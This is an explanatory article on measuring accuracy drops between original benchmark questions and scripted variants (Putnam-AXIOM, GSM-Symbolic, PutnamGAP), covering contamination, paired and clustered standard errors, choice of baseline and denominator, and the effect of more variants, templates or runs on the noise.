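# Measuring accuracy drops between paired test sets: floor effects, unequal sample sizes and noise in small benchmarks

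## Test sets, variants and the statistics needed to compare them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models, and a model's accuracy is the share of those questions it answers correctly. High accuracy can mean that the model has the skill the questions require, or that it memorised the answers during training. To tell these apart, researchers rewrite the questions and test the model again. The published question is the original, and each rewritten version is a variant. The drop is accuracy on the originals (the baseline accuracy) minus accuracy on the variants, in percentage points.

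Such comparisons sometimes rest on very few correct answers. Suppose a model solves 3 of 52 originals and 18 of 260 variants, five for each original. Its accuracy rises from 5.8% on the originals to 6.9% on the variants, but one more correct answer on the originals would have put baseline accuracy at 7.7% and turned the rise into a drop. These counts are hypothetical. The set sizes come from an early version of *Putnam-AXIOM*, a benchmark of university competition problems, which had variants for 52 originals and tested models on five random sets of those variants.

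### Why researchers write variants

The main reason for using variants is contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models on large parts of the web, where most benchmarks can be found. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) argues that writing new questions is expensive and that they can't be expected to stay offline. A script that rewrites old questions can produce new ones whenever an evaluator needs them. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues also simulated contamination by training a model further, after which its accuracy rose far more on the original questions than on the variants.

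Variants also test sensitivity to wording, which can be a weakness even in a model that has never seen the benchmark. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) argued in *GSM-Symbolic* that a schoolchild who understands the arithmetic in a word problem could still solve it with a different first name, so a model that fails when the name changes probably lacks that understanding.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how the expected result depends on whether an edit changes the question's meaning. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning, a model that reasons should still answer correctly, while a model that recalls stored text may fail. If a small edit changes the meaning, the reasoning model should change its answer, while the memorising model may repeat the old one. Memorisation and reasoning can also coexist in one model, and *ReverseMath* (2026)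 raises this possibility as a reason why final answers alone cannot separate them.

*MemoReason* (2026) replaced the familiar entities in documents with fictitious ones and asked nine models questions about the text. All nine had statistically significant drops in accuracy when the replacement changed the correct answer. Only three did when the answer stayed the same, and changes across the nine models ranged from a 6.0-point drop to a 1.5-point gain.

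### The common kinds of variant

The mildest edit is to rename variables or other items in a problem. In Putnam-AXIOM, a script might change the variables x and y to w and v, which leaves the answer unchanged. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, built PutnamGAP, a benchmark that uses four kinds of new name: descriptive words, unrelated nouns, misleading terms and random strings of letters. In one problem, V, the volume of a buoy, becomes "volume", "calendar", "surfacearea" or "mnbvcxza". GSM-Symbolic swaps the names of people, foods and currencies in grade-school word problems.

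Changing the numbers in a problem usually changes the answer too. One Putnam-AXIOM original asks how many points of a grid with coordinates from 0 to 2011 cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral, and the answer is 10,053. In a variant, the coordinates run to 4680 and the answer is 23,398, but the argument is the same. Changing a number affects a problem more than changing a name does because, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out, it alters the problem's mathematical constraints. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping their numbers close to the range of the originals and by imposing conditions such as divisibility, so that answers remained whole numbers.

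Other variants add clauses to a problem. In one GSM-Symbolic problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24 and adds a step to the calculation. Added clauses can also be irrelevant. In another problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The remark about size doesn't change the total of 190 kiwis.

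PutnamGAP also includes a more extensive rewrite that changes the mathematical setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof. In one problem, a buoy made of two cones becomes a single cone, and the solver must follow the same five steps to reach a different equation.

The three benchmarks differ a good deal in how many variants they set against how many originals:

| Benchmark | Originals | Originals with variants | Variants of each | Variants in all |
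|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 100 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Putnam-AXIOM | 522 | 100 | 5 (one in each of five random sets) | 500 |
| PutnamGAP | 1,051 | 1,051 | 5 (four renamings, one new setting) | 5,255 |

The Putnam-AXIOM row is for the 2025 version. Its scripts can generate any number of variants, and the five sets used for testing contain 500 in total. Of the 100 originals that have variants, 63 have variants that change only the variables, and 37 have variants that change both variables and constants. These 100 are the matched originals, the only problems for which an evaluator can directly compare accuracy on the original with accuracy on its variants.

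### Accuracy as an estimate

An accuracy of 3 in 52 describes a model's performance on those 52 questions, but researchers usually want to know how often the model would solve questions of this kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this precise by treating the benchmark's questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The model's true accuracy, p, is its average accuracy over that population. The observed accuracy, k correct answers out of n, is a sample proportion that estimates p with some error.

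The error comes partly from which questions happen to be in the set and partly from the model, which normally picks its words with some randomness and may solve a question on one attempt and miss it on the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing evaluations, warns that two test scores from the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. An evaluator can remove this randomness by always taking the model's most probable next word. The same 52 questions then give 3 correct answers every time, but it remains uncertain how the model would do on other questions.

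Treating the questions as a random sample is an idealisation. Gulati and colleagues chose which originals to rewrite partly by whether a script could rewrite them, and the Putnam problems themselves were not randomly drawn. Standard errors computed on this assumption measure only random sampling variation, so they leave out any bias in the choice of questions.

**The binomial distribution** gives the probability of each possible score. If the model solves each question with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of exactly k correct answers out of n is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. A model with a true accuracy of 7% solves an average of 3.6 out of 52 questions. It solves exactly 3 with probability 0.22, at most 1 with probability 0.11, and 6 or more with probability 0.15. The same model can therefore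 easily score 2% on one set of 52 questions and 12% on another.

**The standard error** measures that spread as the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller estimates it as √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the observed accuracy and n is the number of questions. For 3 correct out of 52, this gives 3.2 percentage points, almost three times the difference between originals and variants in the opening example. Because of the square root, halving the standard error at the same accuracy takes four times as many questions.

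**A confidence interval** is a range of values around the estimate. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. A model that solves 60 of 100 questions has a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval from 50.4% to 69.6%. The 95% is the method's coverage, the share of intervals that would contain the true value if researchers computed them repeatedly in valid applications. It does not mean that the interval from 50.4% to 69.6% has a 95% chance of containing the true value, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Misreadings of this sort are very common. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found them in every group, from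 students to teachers of research methods.

The formula is also unreliable on small sets. For 3 correct answers out of 52, it gives an interval from −0.6% to 12.1%, although accuracy cannot be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that such intervals are usually much too narrow on small benchmarks, and recommend other methods.

### P-values and power

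A p-value measures how well the data fit a hypothesis, in this field usually one of no difference. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis and every other assumption of the calculation were true. Suppose a model answers 9 of 10 true-or-false questions correctly, and the hypothesis is that it guesses. A guesser would get at least 9 right with probability 11/1,024, so the p-value is about 0.011. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

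The p-value of 0.011 also assumes that the ten guesses are independent. If the ten questions were rewordings of one question, a model that guessed once and stuck to its guess would get all ten right half the time, and the p-value would be 0.5. A low p-value can therefore come from a false assumption about the questions as easily as from a skilled model. The p-value is also not the probability that the model was guessing, because the calculation assumes that it was.

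Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. In the true-or-false example, a model needs at least 9 correct answers out of 10 for significance. A model with a true accuracy of 80%, far better than guessing, gets that many with probability 0.38, so the test would miss its advantage over guessing more often than not. With 20 questions, the model needs at least 15 correct answers, and the power rises to 0.80.

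A non-significant result from a test with low power is weak evidence that nothing changed. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even when two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that only one will be significant, which readers will probably mistake for a conflict.

### Paired and independent samples

Two samples are independent if the questions in one have no connection with the questions in the other. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is then √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two accuracies. Samples are paired if each question in one has a partner in the other, as an original question has its variant. An original and its variant are likely to be hard or easy together, so subtracting one result from the other within each pair removes much of the noise caused by differences in difficulty between questions.

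If a model solves 50 of 100 originals and 40 of their 100 variants, with one variant for each original, the drop is 10 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent samples gives a standard error of 7.0 points for the drop and a 95% interval from −3.7 to 23.7, which includes zero. Suppose the model solves both questions in 32 pairs, neither in 42, only the original in 18 and only the variant in 8. The last two groups make up the 26 discordant pairs, in which the model solves exactly one question. Using the within-pair differences reduces the standard error to 5.0 points and narrows the interval to 0.2 to 19.8, which excludes zero, so the paired analysis gives stronger evidence for the same drop.

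The benefit of pairing depends on the correlation between the two sets of results, which is about 0.5 here. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between different frontier models answering the same questions. It seems plausible that the correlation is at least that high when one model answers both an original question and a light rewording of it, though at very low accuracy there are too few correct answers to estimate it reliably.

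When each original has several variants, the original and its variants form a group, called a template, and a model that fails one member of the group will often fail the rest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem in paraphrased questions by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, when it estimates the noise. The opening example has 52 templates, so its 260 variants carry less information than 260 unrelated questions would. The totals also don't show how the correct answers are distributed. The 18 correct variants could come from as few as 4 templates or as many as 18, and those templates could include all 3 whose originals were solved or none of them. A paired analysis needs the result for every question, which is why *evalci* takes a table of items as input instead of two summary scores.

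## What an accuracy drop measures

An evaluator who has the result for every question still has to decide which quantity to compute. The baseline can include all the originals or only the matched ones. A relative drop can have the accuracy on either test set as its denominator. The results on five variants can be combined into one score in several ways, and the final number can describe only these questions or questions of this kind in general. These choices can turn a drop into a rise even when the model and its answers stay the same.

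A definition that settles most of this starts from the template. Suppose a test has m templates. For template i, let oᵢ be the probability that the model solves the original on one attempt, and let vᵢ be the probability that it solves a variant picked at random from all those the script could write. The drop for that template is oᵢ − vᵢ, and the drop for the whole test is the average over templates:

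D = (1/m) × Σ (oᵢ − vᵢ)

An evaluator cannot observe these probabilities directly, so they estimate oᵢ by the result on the original (1 if the model solves it, 0 if not) and vᵢ by the share of tested variants the model solves. If the model solves an original and three of its five variants, the template contributes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Over many repetitions, the resulting estimates of the drop average out to D.

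### The baseline

Putnam-AXIOM shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its 522 originals come from competitions held between 1938 and 2023, and each has a single final answer that software can check. Gulati and colleagues had to add a short last step to 221 of them to get such an answer. For example, one competition problem was to find which positive integers have a certain property, and the benchmark version is to find the sum of the first k of them, which is 2k² − 4k + 3. Even these 221 originals therefore differ a little from the text on the web, and a model that had memorised a published solution would still have to work out the last step.

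They ran each model once on all 522 originals. For the comparison with variants, they averaged accuracy over the five random sets and ran the 100 matched originals again alongside each one. An evaluator could subtract variant accuracy from either baseline. The table does both, in percentages and percentage points, for three well-known models of 2024:

| Model | All 522 originals | 100 matched originals | Variants | Drop from all originals | Drop from matched originals |
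|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.0 | 51 | 43 | −1.0 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 | 30 | 22 | −2.7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.9 | 28 | 27 | −11.1 | 1 |

The right baseline is the matched originals, the 100 problems that have variants. With all 522 originals as the baseline, the three models seem to do better on rewritten problems, because the matched originals are easier for them than the other 422. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 28% of the matched originals but only about 13% of the rest. The matched originals are plausibly more routine, because Gulati and colleagues left out problems whose constants a script could not change and problems whose solutions did not generalise.

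Across all 21 models with both accuracies listed, accuracy on the variants averages 4.5 points lower than on the matched originals. The largest drop is 12 points, for a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Eighteen models scored lower on the variants, two scored the same and one scored a point higher, but the abstract describes a downward trend in every model.

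The main result in Gulati and colleagues' published abstract does not fit these figures either. They report that o1-preview scores 41.9% on the original set and drops by 19.6 points, a relative drop of 46.8%, on the paired variants. That implies a variant accuracy of 22.3%, but the appendix has 43%. The 41.9% baseline is the accuracy on all 522 problems, so it is the wrong one for a paired comparison, but comparing it with the appendix's 43% would have produced a small rise. The source of the 22.3% is unclear. Their accepted conference manuscript repeats the 19.6 points in its discussion and has the same accuracies in its appendix. In a summary for general readers, they wrote that the best model fell from 42% to 22%. They do not explain the mismatch in any of these versions.

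The 8-point drop is a better figure to use than the 19.6-point drop, because both accuracies behind it come from the same 100 problems. The two figures might rest on different questions, since Gulati and colleagues left yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess, out of most of their evaluations, including the chart that compares originals with variants. They found 8 such questions among 60 problems with variants, and at that rate there would be about 13 among the 100. Leaving out 13 questions could turn an 8-point drop into a 19.6-point drop only if o1-preview had solved nine more of them as variants than as originals, which is hard to believe.

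The 2024 version, which has 236 originals and variants for 52 of them, does not have this problem. Gulati and colleagues found that o1-preview solved 26 of the 52 matched originals and an average of 18 variants. This is a drop of 15.4 percentage points, or 31% of the baseline accuracy, and their workshop abstract correctly describes it as a reduction of around 30% against the corresponding originals.

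### The denominator of a relative drop

A relative drop is the drop divided by the baseline accuracy, but some published percentages use a different denominator. Gulati and colleagues report declines of 37.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, 36% for GPT-4o and 17% for o1-preview. The Qwen model solved 33 of the matched originals and 24 of the variants, so its accuracy dropped by 9 points. Dividing 9 by the variant accuracy, 24, gives exactly 37.5%, while dividing it by the baseline accuracy, 33, gives 27%. GPT-4o's 36% also matches division by the variant accuracy (8/22), while the baseline gives 27% (8/30). For o1-preview, the two calculations give 19% and 16%, and because the listed accuracies are rounded, the published 17% could have come from either.

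Dividing the drop by baseline accuracy gives the share of its accuracy that the model lost, which cannot exceed 100%. Dividing it by variant accuracy gives the percentage by which the baseline exceeds the variant accuracy, which has no upper limit. For a model that falls from 40% to 20%, the first ratio is 50% and the second is 100%. For the small Llama model, which falls from 19% to 7%, the ratios are 63% and 171%, both well above the 37.5% that Gulati and colleagues call the steepest drop. The second ratio is undefined for one of the weakest models, which solved 2 originals and no variants.

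An unstated denominator also makes comparisons over time misleading. GPT-4o's published decline was 44% in the 2024 version of Putnam-AXIOM and 36% in the 2025 version, but the two figures use different denominators. The 2024 figure divides by the baseline. GPT-4o solved 9 originals and 5 variants, a decline of 4/9, or 44%. Calculated the same way, the 2025 decline is 27%, so the change between versions is larger than the published figures suggest.

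The percent sign causes similar confusion. The abstract writes the drop of 19.6 percentage points as "19.6 %". A reader who took this for a relative drop would put o1-preview's variant accuracy at 33.7% instead of 22.3%. Giving both accuracies with any drop avoids all these problems, because readers can then do the division themselves.

### Combining several variants

An original usually has one result and its variants have several, so D uses the mean of the variants' results within each template. An evaluator might instead count a template as solved if the model solves a majority of its variants, or only if it solves all of them.

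These rules give very different scores. Suppose a template has four variants and the model solves each independently with probability p. If a majority means at least three, the model passes the majority rule with probability 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴. It solves all four with probability p⁴.

| Chance of solving each variant | Mean of the four | At least three of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
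| 50% | 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 77% | 77% | 77% | 35% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 66% |

The majority rule lowers the scores of models that solve less than about 77% of variants and raises those of better models, while a single attempt at an original is scored without this adjustment. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each question, original or variant, its true drop is zero. Comparing a majority vote over four variants with one attempt at the original would still show a drop of 19 points. For a model with a 90% success rate, the same comparison would show a rise of 5 points. Requiring all four variants to be correct would produce a drop of 44 points for the first model and 24 for the second.

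Independence is one extreme. At the other, a model solves either all the variants of a template or none, and all three rules give the same score. Real models fall in between, so the size of the distortion depends on how consistent the model is, which the evaluator usually doesn't know in advance.

Strict rules are useful for ruling out lucky guesses. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024), which turned the MATH benchmark of school competition problems into scripts that generate variants, argues that a model that solves several versions of a problem, for instance three, probably reasons properly, because repeated success by luck is unlikely. A model with a 20% chance on each version would solve all three less than 1% of the time. But failing one version is not a sign of memorisation, since a model with an 80% chance on each would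 fail at least one of the three 49% of the time.

The paper also defines a "reasoning gap" as the difference between accuracy on the fixed questions and accuracy on the generated ones. It treats a gap of 0 as true reasoning and a gap of 100 as full memorisation. If a question counted as solved only when all three of its versions were answered correctly, the model with the 80% chance would have a gap of 29 points without having memorised anything. A gap of 0 is also ambiguous, because a model that solves nothing in either set has a gap of 0.

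Applying the strict rule to the original too, by running the model on it four times and requiring four correct answers, removes the distortion only if all versions of a question are equally hard for the model. Suppose a model always solves half of the possible versions of a problem and never solves the other half, and the original is equally likely to come from either half. The model then has a 50% chance of answering one original correctly four times, but a 6% chance of answering four different variants correctly. The mean is 50% on both sides, so it correctly shows no drop.

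When templates have different numbers of variants, pooling all the variants gives more weight to the templates that have more of them. Suppose a model solves one original and all eight of its variants, but fails another original and both of its variants. Its baseline accuracy is 50%. Pooling the ten variants gives 80%, an apparent rise of 30 points, because the first template counts four times as much as the second. Averaging within each template and then across templates gives 50%, which is no change. In Putnam-AXIOM, every matched original has five variants, so both methods give the same result.

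### These questions or questions like them

The 8-point drop for o1-preview comes from 100 problems. What it implies about other problems depends on the quantity it is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency that published the report, warns that the two may differ meaningfully and that evaluators must calculate them differently.

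The same choice arises for a drop. Suppose a model has memorised 20 of 100 originals, and always solves them but never solves their variants. For each of the other 80 templates, it solves either every version or none. The average drop over these 100 templates is exactly 20 points, and a repeat with the same problems would give 20 again. If the 100 problems are a random sample from a larger collection, another sample might contain 15 or 26 memorised problems. As an estimate of the average drop over the whole collection, the 20 points have a standard error of 4 points.

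*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by whether a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems. It would when researchers report accuracy on a published benchmark or compare two models on the same problems, so differences in difficulty between problems are not sampling noise. Those differences do count as noise when the problems stand in for a population of tasks, as Miller's standard errors assume.

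Many evaluators want to know a model's accuracy on a wider population of tasks, even when they report only its accuracy on the benchmark. *Format-Following*, for example, is a benchmark of 494 instructions to lay out data in a specified way. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) points out that the benchmark is meant to show how well a model does on tasks like these 494, and that the observed score only estimates this.

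**Memorisation of a benchmark** concerns particular questions. If a model learned the answers to 20 of these problems, its score on them is too high regardless of how it does on other problems, so the fixed set is the right target. In the contamination experiment by Gulati and colleagues, the model solved 23% of the matched originals and 12% of the variants before the extra training, and 80% and 33% afterwards. The drop grew from 11 points to 47, which is good evidence that memorising these problems produces a large drop on them. The experiment does not show how many of them other models have memorised, and applying the result to the 422 originals without variants would require a further assumption, since those problems are harder.

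The rise from 12% to 33% on the variants also suggests that a drop can understate memorisation. Most of the variants change only the names of variables, so a model could solve them by recognising the problem and recalling its unchanged answer. Some of the rise may instead come from methods the model learned in training.

A claim of **general fragility**, the tendency to fail when names, numbers or wording change, is about a whole population of problems. Gulati and colleagues conclude that many current models still rely on memorised material instead of genuine mathematical reasoning, a claim that extends well beyond 100 competition problems. To support such a broad claim, the templates have to resemble the wider population, and the evaluator has to treat variation between templates as noise.

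Fragility alone does not produce a drop. A model that is easily confused by small changes of wording, but has seen neither the originals nor the variants, will sometimes fail only the variant and sometimes only the original. If the two wordings are equally natural, these failures cancel out on average, and the fragility shows up as many discordant pairs. A drop appears when something favours the originals, such as familiarity with the published text, or when the variants are stranger than ordinary questions, like those in PutnamGAP that replace variable names with random strings of letters.

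Other populations matter besides the population of questions, such as the possible wordings of a prompt. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes the fixed-effect fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a result would still hold if materials the experimenter kept fixed were changed. In one of its examples, a researcher asks a model to count how often an item occurs in a list of 20 elements of two kinds. There are 2²⁰ such lists, about a million, and testing many of them gives a precise success rate. However, changing the wording of the prompt or the items to count can change that rate substantially, so it holds only for the wording and pair of items tested.

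A drop also depends on the edits that produced it. If renaming variables made no difference to o1-preview, its overall drop of 8 points would mean a drop of about 22 points on the 37 Putnam-AXIOM templates that also have new constants. The overall drop would also be 8 points if accuracy fell by 8 points on each group, those 37 and the other 63. These possibilities have quite different implications, and the overall figure doesn't show which one is true.

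### Differences in difficulty

All of these choices rest on the assumption that the originals and variants would be equally hard for a model with no memory of the originals. Gulati and colleagues describe their variants as equally difficult but do not report a test of this. The assumption seems reasonable for some of them. In the spiral problem, the answer for a grid with coordinates from 0 to N is 5N − 2, so replacing 2011 with 4680 only makes the final additions slightly longer. When a solution involves factoring a number or checking cases, a new constant could change the difficulty much more, in either direction. The larger numbers in some GSM-Symbolic variants may also change how hard the problems are.

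A difference in difficulty is a bias, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. Suppose a model has memorised nothing but solves 50% of originals and 45% of variants, because the variants have larger numbers and it makes more arithmetic mistakes. With 100 templates, one variant for each and independent results, the standard error of the drop is 7 points, and an evaluator would probably find nothing unusual. With 10,000 templates, the standard error is 0.7 points and a typical 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 6.4 points. The larger test gives strong evidence of a real drop, but none of it is due to memorisation, and a confidence interval can't separate the possible causes.

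Evaluators therefore have to account for difficulty when they design the test. They could give both versions to people who have seen neither, or write new problems, run the same script on them and measure the drop in a model that cannot have seen the output. They could also test one model before and after it has seen the originals, as in the contamination experiment. The questions there were the same both times, so a difference in difficulty cannot easily explain why the drop grew by 36 points. It could explain some or all of the model's initial 11-point drop.

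## How unequal set sizes affect the noise

A script can generate new variants with little effort, so evaluators often produce five or fifty for every original. More variants make the estimate of variant accuracy more precise, but the drop also depends on accuracy on the originals, which extra variants don't help to estimate. Adding variants can therefore reduce the noise in the drop only to a certain point.

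### Independent test sets

The simplest case is two sets of unrelated questions. If the model's true accuracy is p₁ on questions like the n₁ originals and p₂ on questions like the n₂ variants, the variance of the drop, which is the square of its standard error, is

Var(drop) = p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

Each set's variance term shrinks only when that set grows, so the smaller set contributes most of the noise. With 52 originals, 260 variants and a true accuracy of 7% on both, the originals account for five-sixths of the variance, and the standard error of the drop is 3.9 percentage points. It would be 5.0 points with only 52 variants, and still 3.5 points with an unlimited number.

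Most of the possible reduction in standard error comes from the first few variants per original. When the two accuracies are equal, going from one variant per original to five cuts the standard error by 23%, going to fifty cuts it by 28.6%, and an unlimited number would cut it by 29.3%.

### Test sets built from templates

Variants are related to their original and to each other, so a better calculation works template by template. Suppose a test has m templates, each with one original and r variants that a script generated at random. As before, oᵢ and vᵢ are the model's chances of solving template i's original and a random variant of it. The template's observed drop, calculated from the model's results on it, is an estimate of oᵢ − vᵢ.

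This observed drop varies for two reasons. The true drop, oᵢ − vᵢ, differs from template to template, and the observed results scatter around it. A right-or-wrong result with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging r such results within a template divides that variance by r. Adding everything up, and dividing by m because the test averages over m templates, gives

Var(drop) = (1/m) × [σ² + mean of oᵢ(1 − oᵢ) + (mean of vᵢ(1 − vᵢ))/r]

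The first term, σ², is the variance of the true drop across templates. It is zero if every template has the same true drop, and large if the model memorised some originals and not others. In the earlier example of a model that had memorised 20 of 100 originals, every result was certain, so the other two terms were zero. σ² was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which gives the standard error of 4 points.

The second term is the noise from attempting each original once. It is largest for originals that the model solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves. The third term is the same kind of noise for the variants, and is the only term that extra variants reduce. The variance therefore cannot fall below the first two terms divided by m, however large r becomes.

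Miller derived a formula of the same form for two models that answer the same questions. In that formula, σ² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, and each model's answer noise shrinks as the model gives more answers per question. For an accuracy drop, the originals replace one model and the variants replace the other.

An example with no true drop shows how low the limit is. Suppose the model has the same success probability on every version of a template, and these probabilities follow a Beta(4,1) distribution across templates, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The average probability is 80%, and only one template in 16 has a probability below 50%. Because the probability doesn't change between original and variant, σ² is zero. The mean of p(1 − p) is 4/5 − 4/6, or 0.133, for both originals and variants.

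| Templates | Variants of each | Questions in all | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 5 | 600 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,100 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.65 points |
| 400 | 1 | 800 | 2.6 points |

Adding 4,900 variants to the smallest test lowers the standard error by 1.5 points. Adding 300 templates with one variant each halves the standard error with only 600 more questions. The resulting test of 800 questions is much more precise than the one with 5,100, so the total number of questions is a poor guide to precision. A new template takes more work than a new variant, though, because someone has to find an original and write a script for it.

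### Clustered standard errors

The variants of one template are solved the same way, so a model tends to solve most of them or none. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence as the share of the variance in individual results that comes from differences between templates. With r variants per template, the variance of variant accuracy is 1 + (r − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated questions. In the Beta example ρ is 1/6, so the 5,000 variants give the same precision as about 545 unrelated questions. Even an unlimited number of variants of those 100 templates would give only the precision of 600.

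An evaluator who applies the ordinary formula to all the variants will therefore report a standard error that is too small. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for questions that come in groups. For n results with average s̄, the clustered version is

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If results within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If they are always identical, each group counts as one observation.

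Miller compared both formulas on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models, and found that the correction can be large. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On another reading test it was only 10% larger. The third benchmark, MGSM, is the most similar to a set of variants because it has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its ordinary standard error was 0.86 points and its clustered one was 1.62, so the 2,500 questions measured accuracy about as precisely as 700 unrelated ones would.

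For a drop, the evaluator can apply the same idea to the differences. Let dᵢ be the observed drop for template i and d̄ the average of these drops. The standard error is then

SE(drop) = √( Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (m(m − 1)) )

This calculation captures all three terms of the variance formula, because each term makes the observed drops vary. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the terms separately and only has to keep one row of results per template.

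The rows matter a great deal when there are few correct answers. In the report's first example, a model solved 3 of 52 originals and 18 of 260 variants. The formula for independent sets gives a standard error of 3.6 points. Suppose the model solved all 15 variants of the three originals it got right, and one variant in each of three other templates. The standard error is then 0.7 points. If the 18 solved variants instead come from only four templates, and the model failed all four of their originals, it is 4.9 points. Both patterns produce the same two accuracies. (With so few successes, the standard error is itself a rough estimate.)

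### What repeated runs reduce

Running a model several times on the same questions is a common way to make a score more reliable, but whether it helps depends on where the noise comes from. Miller writes the score on a question as x + ε, where x is the model's average score on that question and ε is the random part of a single answer. The variance of a score over n questions is the sum of the variance of x and the average variance of ε, divided by n. Answering each question K times divides the average variance of ε by K but doesn't change the variance of x.

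The choice of numbers and names in each variant adds a source of noise between those two. Suppose a model solves half of a template's possible variants every time and never solves the others. Its vᵢ is 50% and the variance of a single result is 0.25, all of it due to which variant the script generated. If another model has a 50% chance of solving each variant, the variance is also 0.25, but all of it comes from random decoding, the random choice of words as the model writes its answer. Running the same variants again would reduce only the second model's noise.

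| Source of noise | More runs of the same questions | More variants per template | More templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which templates are in the test | no effect | no effect | reduces it |
| Which numbers and names the variants have | no effect | reduces it | reduces it |
| Random decoding on the variants | reduces it | reduces it | reduces it |
| Random decoding on the originals | reduces it | no effect | reduces it |

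With one run per question, the two models above look the same. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Brittlebench*, where they measured how much rewording a prompt changes a model's results. They ran each wording once, so their estimate of the effect of wording includes any decoding noise, and they describe the estimate as an upper bound.

The limit of 3.65 points in the Beta example also depends on running each original once. If all the noise in that example came from random decoding, running each original ten times and each of its 50 variants once would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points. If the model instead always picked the most probable next word, extra runs would only repeat the first result. The noise would then be part of σ² rather than the second term of the formula, and the limit would stay at 3.65 points, provided the originals are typical versions of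 their templates.

For this reason Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12, and decoding adds 1/6. At a temperature of zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so the decoding variance disappears but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is unchanged, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in real comparisons between models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from decoding at a temperature of 0.8 and from question sampling at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

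A temperature of zero may not remove all run-to-run variation either. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists further sources: hardware that does not give exactly repeatable results, randomness in the environment where an AI agent works, and the evaluation procedure itself.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts. On average, a model's five runs either all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems, which leaves little variation for repetition to average out. The median intraclass correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%.

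Zhou and colleagues also tried pooling all 495 runs as if they were separate questions. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for conclusions about new problems. It was about twice as wide as necessary for conclusions about these 99 problems alone, because it counted differences in difficulty as noise. Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues point out that repetition could help more at the higher temperatures common elsewhere.

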